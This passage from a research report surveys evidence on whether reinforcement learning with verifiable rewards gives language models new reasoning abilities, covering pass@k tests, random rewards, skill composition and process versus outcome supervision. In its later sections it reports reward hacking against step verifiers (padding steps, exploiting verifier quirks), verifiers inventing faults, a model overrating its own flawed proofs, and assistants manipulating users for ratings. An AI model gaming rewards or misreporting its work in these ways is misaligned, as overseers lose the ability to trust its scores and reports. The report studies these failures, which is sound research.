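With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six.

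They also removed the AIME problems that the base model sometimes answered correctly without any reasoning, and the same pattern appeared on the remaining 18. The results were similar for programming, where guessing almost never produces a program that passes the tests. Guessing therefore seems to explain little of the result, although the AIME samples are very small.

An ability that appears once in a thousand attempts is usable only if something can pick out the successful attempt. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard 999 failed proofs and keep the valid one, though this takes a thousand times as much computation. Someone asking for advice on economic policy would have no way to find the one good answer. RLVR can therefore make a model much more useful without giving it a new ability.

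The objection also exposes a problem with the test. With an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would form a correct solution. Yue and colleagues stop at 1,024 attempts or fewer, a limit they consider practical. A solution with a probability of one in 100,000 would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts, so the test would usually count it as missing. If training then made it common, the test would count it as a new ability, even though training had only increased its probability, which is reweighting in this report's terms.

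### Choosing among patterns from pretraining

Tracing what RLVR draws on is hard when developers do not publish their pretraining data. Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Absolute Zero*) pretrained their own models on worked solutions in three recognisable formats, two of them kinds of code and the third ordinary English. During reinforcement learning, a 150-million-parameter model quickly switched from a mixture of formats to just one. Most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy came at the same time, while success within 64 attempts later fell slightly.

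During reinforcement learning, models usually settled on the most accurate format. One base model wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and reinforcement learning moved it to the second. Zhao and colleagues then pretrained a new model on twice as much data in the first format. This model settled on the first format, although its solutions in the second had been more accurate, and it ended up less accurate than the earlier model.

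In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model two methods for solving chains of arithmetic operations, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. They then used reinforcement learning on longer chains. Models taught only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60% accuracy. Models taught both reached at least 95%, because they learned which method suited each problem. Reinforcement learning also made existing methods more reliable, but no new method emerged.

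These results make "new ability" harder to define. A model that picks the right method can solve problems it used to get wrong, even though every step comes from methods it could already use.

### Training with random rewards

If training mainly brings out existing abilities, the rewards may not need to be accurate. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models could improve at reasoning even when the rewards were random. Some researchers suspect that the test problems had leaked into the pretraining data. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is clipping, a feature of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates may therefore favour what the model was already likely to write.

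Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so leakage cannot be the whole explanation. They trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, using either correct rewards or rewards assigned at random:

- After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither kind of reward raised accuracy by more than about half a percentage point on average.
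- At the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a starting level of 2.5%. Random rewards raised it by 4.3 points.
- After 5 billion more tokens from a curated, task-focused mixture, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the last result is strong evidence that the model already had much of the skill. But the effect is unreliable. Half of the eight runs produced most of the gain, and across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8. Picking out a successful run would also require correct answers, which would bring back the information the random rewards left out.

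In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Training may have strengthened a general habit of answering mathematics questions properly, and they accept that the change could be as superficial as a better way of choosing each token.

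The large gain from correct rewards at the end of pretraining is harder to interpret because the model could have had a skill that random rewards failed to bring out, or could have learned from being told which answers were right. Its initial accuracy does not show which happened. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

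Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond its base. *ProRL* (2025), which introduces a method for prolonged training, argues that it can. But running the same program for longer may not be enough. In one run described in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extra training caused a sudden drop in programming scores. In other runs, progress stalled as the model abruptly moved away from its reference model, an earlier copy that keeps training from changing it too much. The researchers restored progress by updating this copy and resetting the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Some shorter experiments may therefore have stopped improving for technical reasons, before reaching any limit set by the base model.

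*PRISM* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, one model, Granite-3.3, gradually came to solve problems it initially could not. But without an intermediate stage of training on selected data, most of the models in the study still scored near zero on AIME after reinforcement learning.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) challenge Yue and colleagues more directly in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, and success within 32 attempts also rose substantially. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single attempts but slightly reduced success within 32. They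 conclude that the earlier fine-tuning causes the narrowing that others had attributed to reinforcement learning.

That explanation does not easily fit the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who studied models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Those models may have already seen many worked solutions in pretraining, since most were from the Qwen family, whose developers have not disclosed its synthetic mathematics data.

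Thirty-two attempts are also too few to rule out reweighting. A solution with a 0.5% chance per attempt appears within 32 attempts about 15% of the time, but within 256 attempts about 72%. Training that made this solution common would greatly increase pass@32 without adding a new ability. Some runs on the earliest checkpoints also failed to improve, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful ones. The gains were smaller on harder competition problems.

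Researchers can study this question more closely in chess, where they can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible moves, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened wrong moves. For the larger models, success within 16 attempts (pass@16) stayed nearly flat. A model can therefore gain rare solutions to some puzzles while losing others, and an average pass@k will not show either change.

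### How likely pretraining makes a good answer

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a mathematical account of what a base model has to supply. They compare it with a reference source of answers, such as the pretraining data:

Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

Here x is a question, y is an answer drawn from the reference source, and π and π̂ are the answer's probabilities under the source and the model. Cov_N is the probability of drawing an answer that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than the source is, so lower values are better. Suppose the source produces a proof 10% of the time and the model produces it once in 10,000 attempts. The ratio is 1,000, so the proof counts toward Cov_N if N is 256 but not if N is 2,000.

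Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling, which draws about N answers and keeps the best, works if and only if Cov_N is low for good answers. For training methods such as GRPO, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. Average prediction loss is a poor substitute for Cov_N, because in their experiments a model's predictions could keep improving on average while its coverage got worse.

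Experiments by Bansal and colleagues fit this account. The base model's pass@k predicted its results after reinforcement learning well. On competition mathematics, adding 10 billion tokens of relevant pretraining data increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

Good coverage is easier to achieve for short answers than for long ones. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave base models a few sentences that stated some people's birth years and said that others were born in the same year as one of them. Even models with eight billion parameters could not reliably combine two of these facts to find a birth year, and he argues that such missing skills can be hard to add later. But Mao and colleagues used correct rewards to bring a partly pretrained model to 97.5% accuracy on simple questions about invented facts, some of which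 also required combining two facts. Chance accuracy on those questions was 25%, so a group of eight guesses contains a correct one 90% of the time. The model can therefore be rewarded for correct answers before it has the skill, which would not work for a long proof because a model cannot produce one by guessing.

Chen and colleagues assume that the pretraining data already contains good answers with reasonable probability. But the data contains no proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. The model would have to give the proof some probability by combining things it learned separately, and that probability can become tiny when many steps all have to be right.

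### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail reward also contains very little information. Measured in bits, the most it can provide on average is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward provides the most information, an average of 1 bit per attempt, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, and a token it had given a one-in-eight probability carries 3 bits. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The gap widens as tasks get longer, since a million-token attempt still earns a single reward.

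Yue and colleagues trained a model on 128 problems per step, with eight attempts at each. Over 450 steps, the rewards could have carried at most about 460,000 bits, or 58 kilobytes. That seems very little for teaching competition mathematics from scratch, but it could be enough to choose among methods the model can already use.

Self-play shows why this argument cannot settle the question. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go using less than three megabytes of game results, because it could work out the consequences of the rules for itself. The answer to a mathematical question likewise follows from the question, so a model can get better at mathematics without receiving much outside information. The limit on bits applies more to what a model can learn about the world from the reward, such as whether a drug works, than to what it can calculate for itself.

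AlphaZero also got more training signal from each game than standard RLVR gets from each attempt, because its search supplied a target for every position, while GRPO applies one score to thousands of tokens. The information argument therefore supports the claim that RLVR learns slowly more than the claim that it cannot create new abilities.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more computation per answer typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of his reasoning but considers the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. Even if the estimate is right, it describes the methods used to train those models, and a model given feedback on each step could learn faster.

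## When do separate skills combine into an ability the model lacked?

A model may be able to do every step of a solution and still almost never produce the whole solution. If reinforcement learning then makes it do so often, the model has gained an ability without learning any new step. To test whether this happens, researchers need to know exactly what the model could do before the training. That is hard with ordinary mathematics, because the pretraining data may contain almost anything, so they teach models invented skills instead.

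In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function deletes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Another reverses the string. A problem that nests the two, applying the first to "tihess" and then the second to the result, has the answer "sehit".

The researchers first gave Llama 3.1 8B each function's code and had it work out the function's output for many strings. They kept the correct attempts, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on them, so it had to remember what each function name meant. Then, still without showing the code, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct outputs on nested pairs of functions. The training pairs came from one group of functions, and the tests combined functions from another group,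 which the model had learned only one at a time.

| Training after the first stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts at pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two at once.

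The model trained only on single functions got about 90% of them right. If those mistakes were its only problem, it should have solved about 0.9², or 81%, of the pairs. It solved fewer than 25%, so it was mostly failing to connect the functions. On three-function problems, more than half of its responses ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the nesting, and its most common failure was a mistake inside a single function.

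The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 to make 99. A model that knew the basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions raised this to 35%, while training on single functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had learned to nest string functions but had no Countdown training failed completely. Apparently, a general habit of combining skills transferred, but it helps only when the model already has the skills to combine.

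These results conflict with those of Yue and colleagues, whose base models caught up with the trained ones when given enough attempts. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the model it started from grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' results. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies mostly used problems the base model could already solve, so it had little need to learn anything new.

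### Training only the single steps

*OMEGA* (2025) also reported that separate skills do not combine by themselves. After reinforcement learning, its models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each of two mathematical skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to training that never rewarded the combination.

Yet getting better at single steps is sometimes enough. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, including a number line written in a letter code and a system based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They tested the models on chains of two to five operations, which the models had not practised.

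Their explanation is that gains on single steps multiply along a chain. For example, if training raised the success rate of each step from 30% to 70%, the success rate of a five-step chain would rise from 0.24% (0.3⁵) to about 17% (0.7⁵). The experiments showed a similar pattern. Of the problems that the models never solved in 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable in at least one attempt in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of the step accuracies also correlated strongly with accuracy on whole chains, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

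Wang and colleagues consider this a new ability, but by Yue and colleagues' test, the untrained model could probably already solve the five-step chain, because it would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. This objection is weaker for longer chains, because the same improvement per step takes a ten-step chain from one success in about 169,000 attempts to one in 35. Training has only made existing steps more reliable, but users now get complete solutions that the untrained model would rarely have produced.

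Llama and Gemma models improved most on operations they had been bad at but lost some they had already mastered, while Qwen models mostly kept what they had mastered. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it can make one skill worse if the gains elsewhere are larger. Such losses matter more in chains than in single steps. If the success rate of one operation drops from 90% to 50%, every chain that uses it once succeeds only about 56% as often as before.

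The type of chain may explain why practice on single steps helped here but not with the string functions. A longer problem in these algebraic systems repeats the same kind of operation, much like adding up a column of numbers. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested several types of chain using data structures, such as lists that a program edits by inserting and deleting items. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on single operations and another on sequences, for the same number of training steps:

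- When the task only repeated insertions, practice on single operations helped slightly with sequences.
- When it mixed insertions and deletions, practice on single operations helped little or not at all.
- When it had separate branches whose results the model had to merge, the copy trained on single operations quickly fell to near zero on larger problems, although it was almost perfect on single steps.

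Training on sequences helped in all three cases and generally preserved or improved performance on the single operations. He and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to errors building up and partly to coverage, since sequences produce intermediate states that rarely occur in single-step practice. However, a sequence contains several operations, so the copy trained on sequences also got more practice per problem.

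### Two measurements before training

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that nobody can say whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without knowing what the model could do before training. Qu proposes two measurements. One is full-solution support, which researchers can estimate with pass@k at the largest affordable number of attempts. The other is primitive coverage, which measures whether the model can carry out each necessary skill when told which one to use and given the right starting point:

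c(x) = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ)

Here qⱼ is the model's success rate on skill j of the m skills that problem x requires. The formula takes the lowest rate because one unreliable skill can spoil the whole solution. If the rates are 99%, 95% and 40%, the coverage is 40%.

| Regime | Separate skills | Complete solutions | What training needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Within reach | Ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes the solutions common |
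| Composition-limited | Reliable | Very rare | Examples of combinations, easier problems first, or rewards for intermediate steps |
| Acquisition-limited | Some missing | Very rare | Teaching the missing skills first |

A model might also solve the problem while failing the tests of its separate skills. Qu treats this as a sign that the tests are faulty or that the model is solving the problem another way.

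To locate the difficulty, researchers can also give the model the first few correct steps and see whether it can finish. If a model never solves the problem unaided but finishes 70% of the time after two correct steps, it probably has trouble assembling the solution rather than carrying it out.

Qu tested the framework on two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying F and then G to 71234 gives 12347 and then 42347. Each test problem used two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. Three small models received different supervised training and then the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded them only if every intermediate result was right.

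The table shows single-attempt accuracy on new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
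| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning did not help the two Qwen models, because they produced no complete solutions for it to reward. With a hundred examples of combinations, they produced a few complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then made those much more common.

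Gemma seems to be an exception, since it went from zero to 48% without any examples of combinations. Qu later found in the training logs that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough to get reinforcement learning started. If 0.3% of problems are solvable, a test of 150 will contain none of them about 64% of the time, so Gemma scored zero mostly because the test was small. Developers who want to predict the result of training should therefore sample from the training problems, in numbers close to those training will use.

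The experiment is stronger evidence for full-solution support than for primitive coverage. Models that learned F and then saw 300 combinations still scored close to zero on G alone, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions, so the test of separate skills missed a skill they had. Qu accepts that primitive coverage has not yet been shown to predict anything that full-solution support does not. But learning G separately did help. With the same 100 combinations, models that already knew G could solve some problems and improve further, while models that had not learned it stayed at zero.

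### A disagreement about learning from scratch

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition in the study where their models learned to choose between working forwards and backwards. They chained arithmetic problems so that the model needed each answer for the next part, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. This improved accuracy substantially if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but not at all if it had included only the separate kinds of problem. They conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition but not teach it from scratch, which they acknowledge is in tension with the string-function results.

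The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | String functions | Chained arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 8 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Shortest chain in reinforcement learning | 2 functions | 3 parts |
| Number of training problems | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Attempts at each problem per update | 16 | 8 |
| Chance of guessing the answer | Very low | 1 in 11 |

The most important difference is probably the length of the shortest chain each model trained on. The Llama model could already solve many two-function problems if given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had correct solutions to reward from the start. Llama could learn to handle pairs before it had to find a three-function solution, whereas the model in the arithmetic experiment had to begin with three parts.

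Guessing may have made this worse. The arithmetic used only 11 symbols, so a group of eight random answers would contain the right one about 53% of the time. The model could have received many rewards for incorrect working, which would not teach it to connect the parts. Neither experiment changed these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Training problems can also be too easy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested a model that knew only the backward method on problems of six to nine steps that suited this method. Its initial accuracy was 38.9%. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length raised accuracy to 96.0%, but reinforcement learning on the two-to-five-step problems the model already knew how to solve lowered accuracy on the longer ones to 25.6%. The useful training problems were harder than the ones the model had mastered, but it could still solve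 some of them.

### Building shortcuts out of known steps

Llama had been trained on a great deal of code, including nested functions, before it learned the string functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that this makes new composition hard to distinguish from patterns the model already had. They pretrained a small model from scratch on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings, so they knew everything in its training data.

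The model had to shrink a string to a single letter. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a", so two steps reduce "bae" to "a". The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. It needed shortcuts that were not in its pretraining data, such as turning "bae" into "a" in one move.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After training, it could solve some of them within 16 attempts. It first got better at the ordinary rules, then began to merge them into valid shortcuts, and later reused those shortcuts on other problems. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so it did not specify which shortcuts were valid.

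The model could already solve half of the easiest problems within 64 attempts, and problems at that level made up 60% of its training. Besides knowing the individual rules, it needed to have seen them used one after another in pretraining. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of shrinking steps about the same but scattered them among other steps, reinforcement learning produced far fewer shortcuts.

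Fine-tuning on successful attempts improved faster at first but then levelled off, as it had with the string functions. A simple calculation shows why failed attempts are useful. Take a group of G attempts, of which n succeed. If a particular move appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the push that the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO gives to that move is proportional to:

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

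Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and five of the six failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 5/6, or about −0.33, so reinforcement learning makes the shortcut less likely. Fine-tuning on successes alone would train the model to copy the shortcut from the success that used it. In the experiment, fine-tuning did produce many more invalid shortcuts than reinforcement learning.

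Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four levels, with 16 attempts per problem. These problems were too long to solve with ordinary steps, and before reinforcement learning the model had rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used one type of shortcut on seven of nine circuits, although training had never demonstrated or required it. That shortcut closely resembled ones the model had needed in training, so the result is evidence of modest generalisation.

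### Which combinations are easiest to learn?

A model may complete a longer chain just by repeating a familiar procedure, but a new arrangement of parts requires more than repetition. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated these two kinds of generalisation using Countdown puzzles. Models trained on puzzles with three and four numbers solved about 70% of five-number puzzles and over 40% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

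To test whether models could learn new arrangements of operations, the researchers removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C. The smallest model learned to use the pattern anyway. But it could already write such expressions before training, though very rarely for the right puzzle, so reinforcement learning taught it when to use the pattern rather than the pattern itself.

Some solution structures were harder to learn than others, even with the same number of operations. The table shows how often the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) was right when it used each structure in a four-number puzzle.

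| How the final operation divides the numbers | Final operation is subtraction | Final operation is division |
|---|---|---|
| Two on each side | 92% | 88% |
| Three on the left, one on the right | 81% | 77% |
| One on the left, three on the right | 73% | 61% |

An example of the last structure is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24. The model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to dividing 8 before writing the part that equals one-third. Park and colleagues think this need to plan ahead is the main obstacle. Larger models may partly overcome this obstacle, since the difference between the two lopsided structures was much smaller in a seven-billion-parameter model. Balanced structures remained the easiest, and an early test on formal proofs likewise found that a trained model tended toward proofs with balanced parts.

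*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the same idea to existing problems with checkable answers. It joined pairs of problems so that solving one required the answer to the other, then tested models on chains of three.

| Size of the model | Trained on separate problems | Trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion parameters | 70.1% | 80.4% |
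| 30 billion parameters | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These figures are averages over eight attempts. Models trained on separate problems already solved many of the chains, so the gains show that training on pairs makes composition more reliable, not that it creates an ability the models lacked. Part of the benefit may come from the reward. A mistake in the first problem usually makes the final answer wrong, so rewarding a correct final answer also tends to reward solving the first problem correctly.

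A model can gain an ability it lacked by combining skills if it already has those skills and sometimes produces complete solutions, at least to shorter problems of the same kind. In the fifty-lemma example, a model that proves each lemma 70% of the time would almost never earn a reward for the whole proof, but it would prove a theorem that needs two such lemmas 49% of the time. Training could start with two-lemma theorems and move on to longer proofs as the model improved. Most of the evidence for this comes from small models and artificial tasks, where the researchers knew which skills were needed because they had designed the tasks. In research mathematics, there may be several ways to break a problem down, and nobody may know which skills it needs until someone has solved it.

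## Can people still check the steps when training rewards only the result?

When Llama learned to nest string functions, a program checked only whether its final output was correct. Nobody approved the way it combined the functions or needed to read it. The model still built a new ability out of steps, as the decomposition account predicts. But decomposed oversight also requires a person, or a verifier that person has reason to trust, who can judge those steps. We therefore can't yet conclude from a model's ability to compose skills that anyone can supervise it by checking its steps.

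What training rewards partly determines whether people can still check the steps. Outcome supervision, which most RLVR uses, rewards only the final result. Process supervision rewards each reasoning step, which takes much more human effort but directly trains the model to reason soundly at every step.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained one version on its own attempts that reached the right answer, as STaR does. They trained another to imitate worked solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because the solutions show every step. Human annotators then looked for mistaken steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

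| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Verifier trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Verifier trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Verifier trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

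The first two rows have nearly the same accuracy but differ in how often the reasoning is sound. Out of a thousand problems, the version trained on final answers would give about 150 right answers with flawed reasoning, compared with about 90 for the other version. In one flawed solution, the model worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, wrote that there are "2 days in a day", and still reached the correct conclusion that he uses 12 every two days.

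The size of this difference is uncertain because the two annotators often disagreed. If both had to object to a step for a solution to count as flawed, the share of flawed solutions was 7.9% in the first row and 4.8% in the second. If one objection was enough, the shares were 31.7% and 18.0%.

One verifier was trained only on whether each attempt reached the right answer, yet it agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they used this verifier's scores instead of the final answers as the reward, the share of flawed solutions fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

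*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this effect into a training method. A model reasons about whether a solution is correct, and its reward depends only on its verdict. Attempts that find the faulty step are more likely to reach the right verdict, so training also improves the model's judgement of steps. This argument holds only when a solution's correctness depends on whether its steps are sound, and when the model can't guess the verdict without reasoning about them.

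Mathematics mostly meets that condition, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect supervising the steps and supervising only the result to differ more in other domains. For example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users, so a bad step would improve the measured result.

### 800,000 judgements of single steps

OpenAI tried process supervision on a much larger scale. For Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems, stopping in most cases at the first mistake. A verifier based on GPT-4 learned to predict these labels. It scores a solution by multiplying its estimates that each step is correct:

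score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a solution's score is the product of each step's chance of being right, a solution with ten steps at 95% scores about 0.60. One with nine steps at 99% and one at 20% scores only 0.18, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

The verifier then chose among another model's attempts. Given 1,860 attempts at each of 500 problems, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from exams too recent to be in the training data, with 100 attempts at each, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

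The two verifiers were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, using the large verifier in place of human labellers. Process supervision did better at every dataset size. Some of its advantage over checking final answers arose because an answer key marks a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, but process supervision also beat outcome labels that did not have this problem.

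Step labels can make a rare ability usable. One trigonometry problem required applying several identities in an order that is far from obvious, and the model solved it once in a thousand attempts. A verifier trained on step labels identified the successful attempt.

However, the labellers could judge these steps because the problems were at school level and they had the final answers to help them. Lightman and colleagues used the verifier only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the verifier's scores would stay reliable if that model were trained to raise them.

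### Why DeepSeek-R1 rewarded only results

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first version of the model, R1-Zero, which got rewards only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. The rewards did not depend on what the reasoning said. During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches without being told to.

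DeepSeek had two reasons for this choice. Its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, which is close to Silver and Sutton's argument about human prejudgement. They had also tried step rewards and reported three problems:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Models labelled steps unreliably, and people could not label enough of them.
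- A model trained against a learned verifier finds ways to get high scores without reasoning better, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the verifier to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek's researchers reported in the R1 paper that verifiers that score each reasoning step were useful for ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had found, but did not help enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. They added that their failures did not prove the approach could not work.

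Later work suggests that *DeepSeek-R1* goes too far in calling the hacking inevitable. Cheng (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traces some of it to summing the step scores. With a sum, 20 trivial steps that score 0.9 each get 18 points, while five substantial steps with the same scores get 4.5, so the model gains by padding. If the lowest step score sets the reward, both solutions get 0.9. In Cheng's experiments, summing made training collapse at the start, while taking the minimum did about as well as rewarding correct answers. The best model also used a small share of rewards for correct answers, so it still depended partly on an answer key.

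Models can exploit verifiers in ways other than padding. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that step verifiers learn from imperfect labels and have systematic quirks that a model can exploit without reasoning better. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step verifiers typically fail on mathematics harder than the standard school and competition datasets, and do worse than a general model prompted to criticise each step. This weakness is serious because oversight most needs verifiers on problems harder than the ones people labelled.

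*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned verifier with a program that checks whether each step's inputs and outputs are of the right type. A model's persuasive wording can't affect this check. But if a step should return a whole number, the check may accept the wrong number, even though it will reject a sentence.

### A verifier for written proofs, and a verifier for the verifier

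Proofs in ordinary language usually have no final answer that a program can check, so DeepSeek returned to learned verifiers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts the score. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's prediction.

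This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's criticisms as well, and trained a "meta-verifier" to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward for accurate scoring by the meta-verifier's grade, so a made-up criticism received no reward even if the score was right. The meta-verifier's average grade for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the verifier was trained to raise that same grade.

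The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Its new reward was:

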